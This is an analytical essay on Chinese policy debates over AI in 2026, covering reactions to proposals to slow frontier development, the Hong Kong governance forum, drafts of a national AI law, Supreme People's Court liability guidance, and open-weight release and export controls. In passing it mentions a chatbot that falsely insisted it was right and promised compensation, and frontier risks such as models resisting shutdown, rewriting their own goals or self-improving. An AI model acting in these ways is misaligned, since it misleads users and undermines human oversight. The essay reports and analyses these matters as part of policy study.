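The state newspaper Global Times responded within a day with *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted a commentator who called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance. He asked all sides to promote open and inclusive AI development.

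Guo's statement was milder than some later accounts of it. Faisal (2026) writes in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that the ministry dismissed the proposals as an attempt to preserve American technological supremacy. In the remarks Global Times published, Guo did not make that accusation, deny that AI was dangerous or discuss how fast it should develop. The accusation came from experts the newspaper interviewed over the following days.

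| Expert | Position | View of the American debate |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang Ligang | Technology commentator | Amodei says he needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back |
| Xiao Qian | Vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Anthropic wants protection from Chinese open-source rivals |
| Liu Shaoshan | Robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei | Making AI sound dangerous raises a company's political importance and its valuation |
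| Xin Qiang | Specialist on the United States at Fudan University | Fear of China is pushing safety aside in American policy |
| Ma Jihua | Telecoms analyst | Every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running |
| Li Yong | Researcher at a Chinese trade association | The talk of runaway AI is an excuse for investments that have not brought a decisive lead |

The critics had good evidence for the fourth claim. Amodei had openly said that he wanted to slow China and widen the American lead. In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic had also written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Some foreign critics had doubts too: Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it.

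The argument about profits is weaker, because a company can have a selfish reason to say something true. Anthropic does gain if customers can't buy from Chinese rivals, and both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Huawei also profits from a faster pace, and that doesn't make Xu wrong. Liu accepted this point in part, since he told the newspaper that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

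Several American politicians rejected Amodei's idea, including Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Global Times then extended the charge to them as well, when *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported on 16 September the view of Chinese experts that both camps wanted to contain China. This version of the suspicion is almost impossible to disprove, because neither slowing down nor refusing to would count as evidence of American good faith.

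The newspaper also blamed the United States for taking safety too lightly. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin criticised Washington for letting rivalry distract it from long-term risks, and Chen observed that winning a race would not remove shared dangers. The article described recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in some detail. State media were evidently willing to publicise the dangers of American AI as long as the remedy didn't involve American limits on China.

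### The experts who wanted talks

Other Chinese experts focused on how China and the United States could cooperate. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) came out on 24 September, as Xi arrived in the United States to meet Trump. In it, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy distinguished competition over chips and models from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological dangers and loss of control over agents.

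Sun wanted both governments to name the departments responsible, agree on which incidents they must report to each other, and hold regular meetings between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo proposed a channel for AI crises, with clear conditions for using it. Zhou said people understand AI's benefits better than its possible harms, and that uncertainty about the harms makes them more afraid.

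Neither proposal limits how fast anyone develops AI, which probably made both easier to accept. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, had urged the two governments to also discuss moderating the speed of development in their September dialogue. The governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents but not on speed, so the result was much closer to what Sun and Zhou had asked for.

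### The Hong Kong forum

The argument resumed on 30 November, when Amodei and Altman each published another essay and disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work. According to Faisal, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and used the time to improve security around its model weights and clean up training data. Altman said OpenAI's slowdown had come "at a real competitive cost". These are the companies' own accounts of fairly short delays, but they contradict Ma's prediction that no company would slow down.

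Two days later, several senior Chinese figures responded at a forum on AI cooperation and governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which hosted it with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes in detail the *South China Morning Post*'s report on the exchange.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, was the most direct. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted them to focus on making systems trustworthy, and would restrict only those that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

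Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He said AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation, and he called for mandatory reporting of incidents.

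Xue Lan, who moderated the session, was more cautious. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know when a model was about to cross the limits set for it. He did not endorse a slowdown, so the disagreement was about how far people can rely on safeguards.

His warning is a serious problem for Gao, because a rule that restricts only dangerous systems depends on someone being able to identify them beforehand. If the developers themselves can't, regulators will either restrict some harmless systems as a precaution or discover the dangerous ones too late.

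Gao's exception is also wider than it sounds, because an AI system that redesigns its successor could well exceed its original design limits. Much of the session was about this process, known as recursive self-improvement, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. Amodei's newest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Depending on how Gao defines his terms, he might restrict some of this work more severely than Amodei, who would let it continue slowly.

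Gong's comparison with aviation raises a similar difficulty. An airline can't put passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, which can take years, and regulators sometimes ground a whole fleet after an accident. Market forces don't decide how long either takes. AI rules modelled on aviation would probably delay some releases, as Amodei's outside evaluators would. Gong and Amodei may disagree more about who has the authority to delay a release, since Gong distrusts company chiefs and Amodei distrusts the Chinese government.

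The official news agency's Chinese-language report, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), covers the hosts, the theme of trustworthy and inclusive AI, and the opening speeches, but leaves out the dispute about slowing down. It quotes Harry Shum, the chairman of the university's council, as saying that the question for AI had changed from what it can do to what it should do.

### Whether the position is consistent

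A person can fear advanced AI and oppose a slowdown without contradiction, because the four claims are separate. Whether that position is sensible depends on which of the other claims they reject.

The argument that danger is far away has become hard to defend. Huang can still make it about human-level AI, but Zheng thinks self-improvement has begun, and the Hong Kong panel accepted that it was already a problem. Anyone who agrees with Zheng and the panel needs another reason not to slow down.

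A second argument against slowing is that China is behind, so dangerous AI would arrive at the same time whatever Chinese developers did. This is a reasonable objection to China slowing down alone if the gap is large. But Qi's article cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%. Commentators who celebrate how close China has come can't easily argue that its pace is irrelevant. The argument also doesn't apply to a slowdown by both countries.

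Distrust of American motives justifies rejecting Amodei's whole package, because his essay asks for measures against China as well as restraint. But it doesn't show that going slower would fail to make AI safer. A critic who objected only to the unfairness could propose equal limits on both countries, without chip controls. None of the critics in Global Times or on the Hong Kong panel is known to have done so. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin did sign a proposal of roughly that kind in 2025, for a ban on superintelligence that would apply to every country.

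Gao, Gong and Huang make the most defensible argument, that good safeguards make a general slowdown unnecessary. But they still need to explain what a developer should do when a model is ready before its safeguards are. If they think the developer should wait, they favour a slowdown in some circumstances and disagree with Amodei mainly about how common those circumstances are. If they think the developer should go ahead, it is hard to see how seriously they take the danger.

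Politics may partly explain what Chinese experts leave unsaid. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that they speak fairly freely until the leadership settles on a view, and then avoid contradicting it. When Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, there was little official position to contradict. By December 2026 Xi had spoken of preventing loss of control and the foreign ministry had denounced fear-mongering, so an expert could safely call AI dangerous and oppose the American proposals. An expert who privately wanted a slowdown had good reason not to say so in Hong Kong.

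## The dispute over a national AI law

Several of the safeguards that Chinese experts prefer to a slowdown, such as the mandatory incident reports that Gong Ke called for in Hong Kong, would be easier to enforce if a law required them. Ministries already impose many requirements on AI companies, but mostly when a company offers a service to the public. Since 2023, legal scholars have debated whether China needs a single law to cover what these requirements leave out. The government promised one that year, later stopped mentioning it in its plans, and began promising it again in 2026.

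### The AI law on the official agenda

A bill of this kind normally starts in a ministry. The Ministry of Justice reviews the text, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee. The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a yearly plan of the bills they expect to handle. A bill's place in these plans is the best public sign of how far it has progressed.

The State Council first listed an AI law in its plan for 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. DigiChina described the listing as a quiet announcement. The bill appeared again in 2024, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. By late 2025, AI Safety in China had concluded that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent.

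Officials then returned to the subject several times in 2026. In its annual report in March, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, as Global Times (2026) reported, and the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed that research up. Her deputy Wu Zeng went a little further and spoke of advancing "comprehensive" legislation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). The State Council used the same word in its legislative plan of 11 May. But the passage is in the preface, which describes general aims, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

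The legislature's plan, published the same day, is less encouraging. The Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 34 bills for debate during the year, 15 already under way and 19 new. They include laws on prices, farming and teachers, but not AI. The plan lists the "healthy development of AI" only among the preparatory projects, alongside laws on pharmacists and blood donation. Officials are to continue researching and drafting these, and the committee will schedule a debate if circumstances allow. The committee's leaders amended the plan on 20 April, more than a month after the justice minister's promise, and still left AI in this group.

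The NDRC has since been the most insistent, making promises in July and November. In November, according to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng described a "basic, comprehensive" law as part of the main framework of China's AI legislation. He promised faster work on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

In early December 2026, the AI law had the government's support but no public official draft and no date for a first debate. The leaders of the Standing Committee approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025. If they keep to that timetable, they will soon decide whether to move AI up to the list of bills for debate in 2027. That decision will be better evidence of the law's progress than another press conference.

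### What the scholars have drafted

While the government hesitated, scholars wrote their own drafts. These have no official status, though the scholars often advise officials. The two best known are the Model AI Law, led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), and the Scholars' Proposal, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. A group at Nanjing University added a third in April 2026.

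| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Proposal | AI Basic Law 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | August 2023 | March 2024 | April 2026 |
| Lead author | Zhou Hui, CASS | Zhang Linghan | Chen Kun, Nanjing University |
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
| Main way of controlling risk | Permits for AI on a "negative list" | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Banned uses and a high-risk category |
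| Advanced models | Special duties for developers of foundation models | Large foundation models can count as critical AI | Some powerful capabilities count as high-risk |

The negative list is the strictest proposal in the table. Under the Model AI Law, a company would need a permit before developing or offering any product on the list, but would only have to register its other products. The draft would also create a national AI office to run the system. This would give China a single main AI regulator, but the CAC, MIIT and other bodies would have to give up some of their power or accept a new rival. No ministry has publicly opposed the law on these grounds, but concern about losing power or gaining a rival could help explain the slow progress on a national law.

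Zhang's group chose a lighter system, in which companies do not need advance permission. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft requires developers and providers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products and to set up human supervision and audits. It encourages developers to build limits on use into their products. It also commits the state to expanding computing power and opening up public data, so it is partly a law for promoting industry. The version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* makes developers, providers and users each liable for their own activities.

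Chen's draft is deliberately short because he wants a basic law followed by separate laws on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. The Nanjing text is the basic law, and it leaves most details to ministries. According to Concordia AI, its banned uses include terrorism, the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The high-risk category includes AI in courts, hospitals, schools and hiring. It also includes systems whose capacity for "social mobilization" or for spreading content on a large scale might cause systemic risk, a provision that is probably more useful for censorship than for preventing loss of control.

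A 2025 update of the Model AI Law added protection for whistleblowers and required ethics review in more cases, according to Concordia AI. The whistleblower clause could matter a great deal for frontier safety because Chinese developers publish few test results, so an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a model failed a safety test. Currently, an employee who reports such a failure has little reason to expect protection.

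The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University, whose law school and three legislative research institutes released version 1.0 in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it with everyday disputes over whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and how the victim of a deepfake video can gather evidence. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also dealt with companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many approvals before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. One of its main attractions is less paperwork, whereas the leading draft in 2023 proposed a new licence. China's legal debate has moved towards industry's position even as the models have become more dangerous.

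### Zhou Hui's case for one law

In a long academic essay in late 2025, Zhou Hui made the fullest recent argument for a comprehensive law. He argues that China's present system, which combines high-level principles with low-ranking administrative rules, leads to weak enforcement, poor coordination and confusion about who is in charge. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because AI's risks affect the whole of society. He also thinks that a country without its own AI law will have less say in global rules.

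His law would cover AI from design and training to retirement. It would promote development, prevent harm, and stop public bodies and private companies from using AI to expand their power improperly. The last aim is unusual in Chinese writing on AI safety, which covers what companies do with AI much more than what the state does with it.

Zhou also cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposes a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to AI Safety in China, he sees this as a further measure to follow the comprehensive law.

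For frontier risks, the lack of a clear power to stop a company is a better reason for a national AI law than the general untidiness of the present rules. The Chinese state can already intervene without such a law, as it did when it halted Ant Group's listing. But officials acting informally may hesitate if nobody knows whose decision it is, and a dangerous model might leave them little time to work that out. Registration does not help if the company only uses the model internally. If a law set out published conditions, companies would also know in advance what would lead the state to intervene.

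Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law.

### Zhang Linghan on adapting the whole system

Zhang, who leads the rival draft, has argued that it is no great failure that the draft has not become law. In two essays in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*, she argued that China's approach to AI legislation was evolving and had not stalled. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, she says that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that their new wording shows the strategy is becoming broader. In her view, AI affects so many areas of law that the state has to adapt the whole system, and one way to do this is to add AI provisions to laws already under revision, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law.

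Some evidence supports this. The 19 new bills in the Standing Committee's plan for 2026 include the Road Traffic Safety Law but not the AI law. The committee also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, in that law's first revision since it took effect in 2017. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and security oversight. It will also promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

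That article also shows the weakness of Zhang's approach. It is in a chapter on what the state supports and promotes, and Concordia AI found that it did not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. An amendment is limited to the subject of the law it amends. Traffic law can deal with a car that misreads a road sign, but no existing law obviously covers a model that resists shutdown or helps someone make a toxin. Unless lawmakers write a new law, these dangers are likely to continue to be covered only by voluntary standards.

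Zhang's claim is therefore more convincing for ordinary uses of AI than for frontier risks. As a forecast, it was partly wrong, because the State Council returned to comprehensive legislation within about a year. She could reply that Wang's November promise of a basic law together with narrower rules is close to the integrated strategy she described. "Evolving" is also a safe word for someone who advises the government, because it is hard to think of a legislative plan that would clearly refute it.

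### The case for waiting

Other writers oppose a comprehensive law for now. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that "conditions are not ripe" for unified legislation and that a systematic law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The legal community was publishing widely about a possible AI law at the time. State media would probably not have carried both articles if the leadership had already decided to pass a law quickly.

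The rigidity of a national law is a real problem because AI changes quickly. If lawmakers had written thresholds for dangerous models in 2023, they would probably have based them on the computing power used in training, and Chinese developers have since found ways to get much more out of limited chips. A ministry can revise its rules in months, whereas changing a law requires going back to the Standing Committee. Xu Anbiao, a member of that committee, told Global Times that AI legislation was difficult for the whole world and had to balance regulation and protection.

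A national AI law does not have to contain technical thresholds. The Nanjing draft deals with the objection by setting out principles and leaving details to ministries, but this also leaves much of the fragmentation that Zhou complains about. A very short law might make China's system look unified while the CAC and MIIT carried on much as before. The parts of a law that are essential for frontier safety are also the ones that change least with technology: who may stop a dangerous project, who must report an accident, and whether an employee can raise the alarm without being punished. Lawmakers could settle these now and leave technical thresholds to standards committees.

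Waiting for a national law also favors growth, because cities have started to legislate on their own and have written mostly pro-growth rules. In July 2026 Xiamen and Hangzhou each asked for comments on draft regulations to promote the AI industry, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Judges had to decide AI cases before the legislature acted, because people were already suing. In June 2025 a chatbot user asked about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that the user sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did so, but the court dismissed the case, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. In another case, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented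 a criminal charge against someone.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. In presenting its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), the court said it had relied on existing laws, such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, because China had no dedicated AI law. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, stresses that the document is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. It cannot create new law, but lower courts will take it seriously.

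Its most important rule concerns fault. Chinese law has three main ways of assigning liability for harm:

- **Ordinary fault:** the injured person has to show that the defendant did something wrong.
- **Presumed fault:** the defendant has to show that it did nothing wrong.
- **No-fault liability:** the defendant pays either way.

The court made ordinary fault-based liability the default for AI, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how great the risk was, and what the developer did or could have done to prevent the harm.

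This rule is the most lenient of the three for developers, and the court chose it partly to avoid discouraging a young industry. It still gives companies a reason to do some safety work, because a company that ignored a well-known safeguard will find it harder to deny fault. Zhao expects records of training data and safeguards to matter in court, but they could also count against a company if they show that its engineers foresaw a danger and went ahead.

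Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that self-driving cars and similar machines come under product liability because they can injure people directly. The main issue is then whether the product was defective. Generative AI, by contrast, mostly produces information. If it defames someone, the provider becomes liable when it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. This distinction works for chatbots and cars, but less well for an agent that produces only digital output and yet shuts down a hospital's computers, because a complaint made after the accident comes too late to help.

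The drafting exposed the same disagreements as the debate over the law. In state broadcaster CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said the biggest argument was over whether rules would hold back innovation. He defended the result with a version of the slogan in Zhang's title, that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. But People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) reports a call at a meeting of the court's judicial committee for judges to curb developers' urge to profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

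Because opinions differed too widely, the court left open whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated content and whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said so in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The Zhejiang draft, which came out about a month later, proposes an answer on training data.

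The guidance does little about catastrophic risks. Courts act after someone has been harmed, and they need a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. The threat of damages is weak if the possible harm exceeds the company's value, since the company can lose no more than it has. Liability law therefore cannot replace Zhou's safety valve or tests before release.

### How much the drafts have mattered

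Three years of drafting have not produced a law, and Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance seemed to have little influence on policy. The law's timing supports this judgment. Scholars published drafts in the years when the bill slipped down the agenda, and its return in 2026 was more likely due to Xi's interest in AI and the planning agencies' confidence in Chinese models than to their drafts.

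The scholars have had more success with details. The court's guidance shields people who release code modules for free as open source, provided they have publicly explained the code's functions and risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The 2024 version of the Model AI Law had proposed a similar exemption. The resemblance does not prove that the judges copied it, since they also consulted companies, lower courts and government departments. But ideas in an unofficial draft can evidently reach an official document without action by the legislature.

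The rival drafters also agree on more than their drafts suggest. In October 2025 Zhou Hui and Zhang co-wrote an article in *Science* with Zhu and other colleagues, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. Zhu and colleagues defend China's existing rules as friendly to innovation, because the rules focus on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the release of open-source models. They want the government to harmonise and simplify these rules, perhaps in a single law.

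That programme would appeal to Alibaba and DeepSeek because it would reduce their paperwork. However, the article also warns of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommends more caution with frontier ones. Concordia AI notes that it urges Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures. Employees of two leading developers therefore signed a request for their own industry to show more evidence of safety. They did not specify who should check that evidence or what should happen if it is poor, and a law that only simplified the existing rules would not settle either point.

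## The dispute over releasing open-weight models

Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the *Science* article's warning about misuse while both companies were publishing open models. These positions can be consistent, since a person can think that open release has served China well and still doubt that it suits a model able to hack into a bank. People who agree about most of AI's dangers therefore disagree about whether to publish weights.

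Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block an abusive customer or switch the model off. Users can remove the safeguards with further training, and a flaw found later stays in every downloaded copy.

Defenders of open release can reply that open models tend to be weaker than closed ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15% in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, though they think it could keep closing. The gap offers limited reassurance, because a criminal may prefer a somewhat weaker model without safeguards to a stronger one that refuses to help.

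### What China gains from open release

The benefits of releasing open models come sooner than the harms and are easier to count. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Singapore's national AI programme based one of its models on Qwen. A speaker on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* says people in China have hoped for 15 years to build technology that foreigners would adopt instead of American technology. TikTok was an early success, but open models go further because foreign companies build their own products on them.

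Trivium China calls this a once-in-a-generation opportunity for Beijing, particularly while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives. American policy has made Chinese open models more appealing. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A foreign ministry or bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines cannot be cut off in this way.

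Within China, open models also make the AI+ plan's adoption targets easier to meet, because a hospital or factory can adapt one without sending its data to an outside supplier.

For the developers, the benefits are less clear. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier open model costs around $200 million, and people who download it don't have to pay. Releasing a free model can make an obscure laboratory famous, but the laboratory still needs income. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites technicians at Moonshot who said that the company's research team favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance publishes some models and keeps others closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed. Meinhardt and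 colleagues doubted in 2025 that the business strategies behind open models would last. Some Chinese developers could therefore stop releasing open models for commercial reasons, without any action by a regulator.

### Who wants limits

China's leadership publicly supports openness. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and Xi endorsed open source at the World AI Conference the next day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). His endorsement fits Sheehan's account in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that China has pitched itself to the world as the open and cooperative partner for more than three years.

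However, the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* points out that Xi used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness" (开源开放), which dates from the 2017 AI plan and covers almost any sharing of research or technology. In March 2026 Xinhua applied it to chip architecture. Xi therefore did not promise that China would keep publishing frontier weights, and officials could restrict the largest models without contradicting the slogan.

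Economic planners have reasons to want both openness and limits. Open models spread AI through industry and give the National Development and Reform Commission something to offer developing countries. Yet in closed-door talks that began in June 2026, the commission also discussed restricting foreigners' access to China's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

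Security officials have two worries, and the remedies conflict. One is misuse, since criminals in China as well as abroad can use a published model that is good at hacking. The other is the leakage of Chinese know-how to foreign rivals. RANE reports that officials at the July talks also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law. A rule against misuse has to be strictest for public models, while a rule against leakage can exempt anything already public because there is nothing left to protect.

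Safety researchers tend to favour a threshold for release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open models, proposes a general one, under which developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. China's nearest equivalent is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which calls for developers to control who uses a yellow-zone model. They cannot do this once the weights are public. Applied strictly, the framework would already have counted against publishing many of the models that the laboratory tested for biological and chemical misuse.

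Some people who worry about catastrophe don't accept this conclusion. Fu Ying, for example, has defended open models. By September 2026, the disagreement was prominent enough for Concordia AI to publish "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?", an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits of open weights.

So far regulators have not stopped a major release. Tech Policy Press concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, but officials may also have lacked an agreed procedure for blocking a release. The export controls proposed in October would provide part of that procedure.

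### The export controls of October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the proposal on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. According to the official text, which Xinhua reprinted, it would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

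An annex sets out the technical conditions. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), an article in the magazine Southern Window, explains most of the conditions in the table below, and Xinhua reports the two on hacking. "Core" and "important" data are official categories of sensitive data, with core data the more sensitive.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Ban |
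| Models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Licence |
| Core technology of large models that used at least 10²⁶ training operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten | Licence |
| Agents that pass certain tests, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once | Licence |
| High-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban |
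| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the third row. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. Because rankings change, a small, efficient model could fall under the controls next year without any change in the rules.

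These thresholds look severe until one reads the exceptions. The commerce ministry's spokesman said that the deciding question was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. According to Xinhua, the main ways of reaching foreign users would then work as follows:

- **Already published weights and papers:** outside the controls.
- **New open-source releases:** automatic licences, which the ministry says companies will receive more or less as soon as they apply.
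- **Access through the developer's servers, apps or websites:** outside the controls.
- **Installation abroad on the developer's own cloud:** a licence, which can be automatic.
- **Other local installation abroad:** a licence.

These exceptions are the main reason to think that open release will continue. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions both the exemption for existing open models and the automatic licences for future ones in its summary. Concordia AI called the controls "not the end of open weight".

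Early practice supports them. Companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and must do so until the final catalogue takes effect. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-media account and was trying to calm foreign fears of a ban, but a false claim about two well-known companies would have been easy to expose.

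Companies also helped to shape the proposal. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the July talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had covered restrictions on the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two lawyers who took part in later discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the text had changed repeatedly over several months and reflected many of the companies' requests. The resulting proposal is far milder than keeping the best models in China.

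The exceptions make little sense as protection against misuse. A developer that wants to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's computers may need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse, but it can expect an automatic licence if it publishes the same weights for anyone, including criminals, to download. The arrangement is easier to understand as a defence against losing companies and know-how. Registration covers cases in which a foreigner takes control of the owner of a Chinese technology, as Meta tried to do when it agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Rong sees that case as an important push towards the new rules.

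The ban on malware tools is the part most relevant to misuse, but its scope is uncertain. It plainly covers a specialised program that writes and disguises viruses. It is less clear whether it covers a general coding model that can do the same after someone removes its safeguards. The answer matters because companies can apply for licences for restricted technologies but cannot export banned ones at all, according to Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers. In late October, companies were still waiting for clearer operating instructions.

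Even an automatic licence gives the state new powers, because officials learn about a release beforehand and have a legal channel for objecting if the ministries later decide that some models no longer deserve automatic approval. In July, Trivium China expected that Beijing might tighten control over the distribution of weights while continuing to promote open source, and the draft allows both.

### When a model is too good at hacking

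Suppose a Chinese start-up's testers find that its newly finished model can turn recently disclosed flaws in common software into working attacks, often enough to cross a danger threshold the company set in advance. The company has four main options.

| | Full release | Delayed release | Developer's servers only | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse it | Anyone, immediately | Anyone, after the delay | Users who get past the filters | Staff, or thieves who steal the weights |
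| Can the company withdraw it? | No | Only before publication | Yes | Yes |
| Who can use it for defence | Everyone, at the same time as attackers | Chosen partners first | Approved users | The company itself |
| October export draft | Automatic licence, unless the malware ban applies | The same | Outside the controls | No export takes place |
| Likely supporters | Open-source researchers, promoters of Chinese technology abroad | Developers under pressure to show caution, some safety researchers | Sales teams, regulators who want a company to hold responsible | Security officials, safety researchers if the danger is extreme |

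The last row is partly inference, because few of these groups have said publicly what they would do in such a case.

**Full release** keeps the start-up's promise to its users and gives security teams everywhere a strong tool for finding flaws in their own systems. But attackers get the tool on the same day, and they need only one unrepaired system to break in. A planner who counts foreign downloads would like this option best, and a diplomat might too, because the World AI Cooperation Organization's members want access to models more than they want another declaration.

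**Delayed release** helps if the time is used to reduce risks. In two weeks, the length of time Zhipu held back GLM-5.3, a developer could strengthen safeguards or let software makers find and fix flaws. But users can still remove safeguards from published weights, and many hospitals and small firms install fixes months late, so a two-week delay protects organisations that can act that quickly. The option is popular partly because it is easy for a company to do and still looks responsible.

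If the start-up offers the model only through its own servers, it can check customers' identities, watch for attacks and cut off their access. The CAC would probably be comfortable with this, since a public service in China must register and has an operator whom officials can punish. An open release faces fewer of these checks because China's generative AI rules focus on services.

The drawback of keeping weights closed is that the company must find enough chips to run the model for its users, whereas users of open weights supply their own. In May 2026, Chinese researchers told two visiting journalists that they lacked advanced chips both to train and to run models, Lawfare reports. Keeping a model on its own servers is therefore harder for a Chinese start-up than for OpenAI, and American chip controls add to the pressure to release weights.

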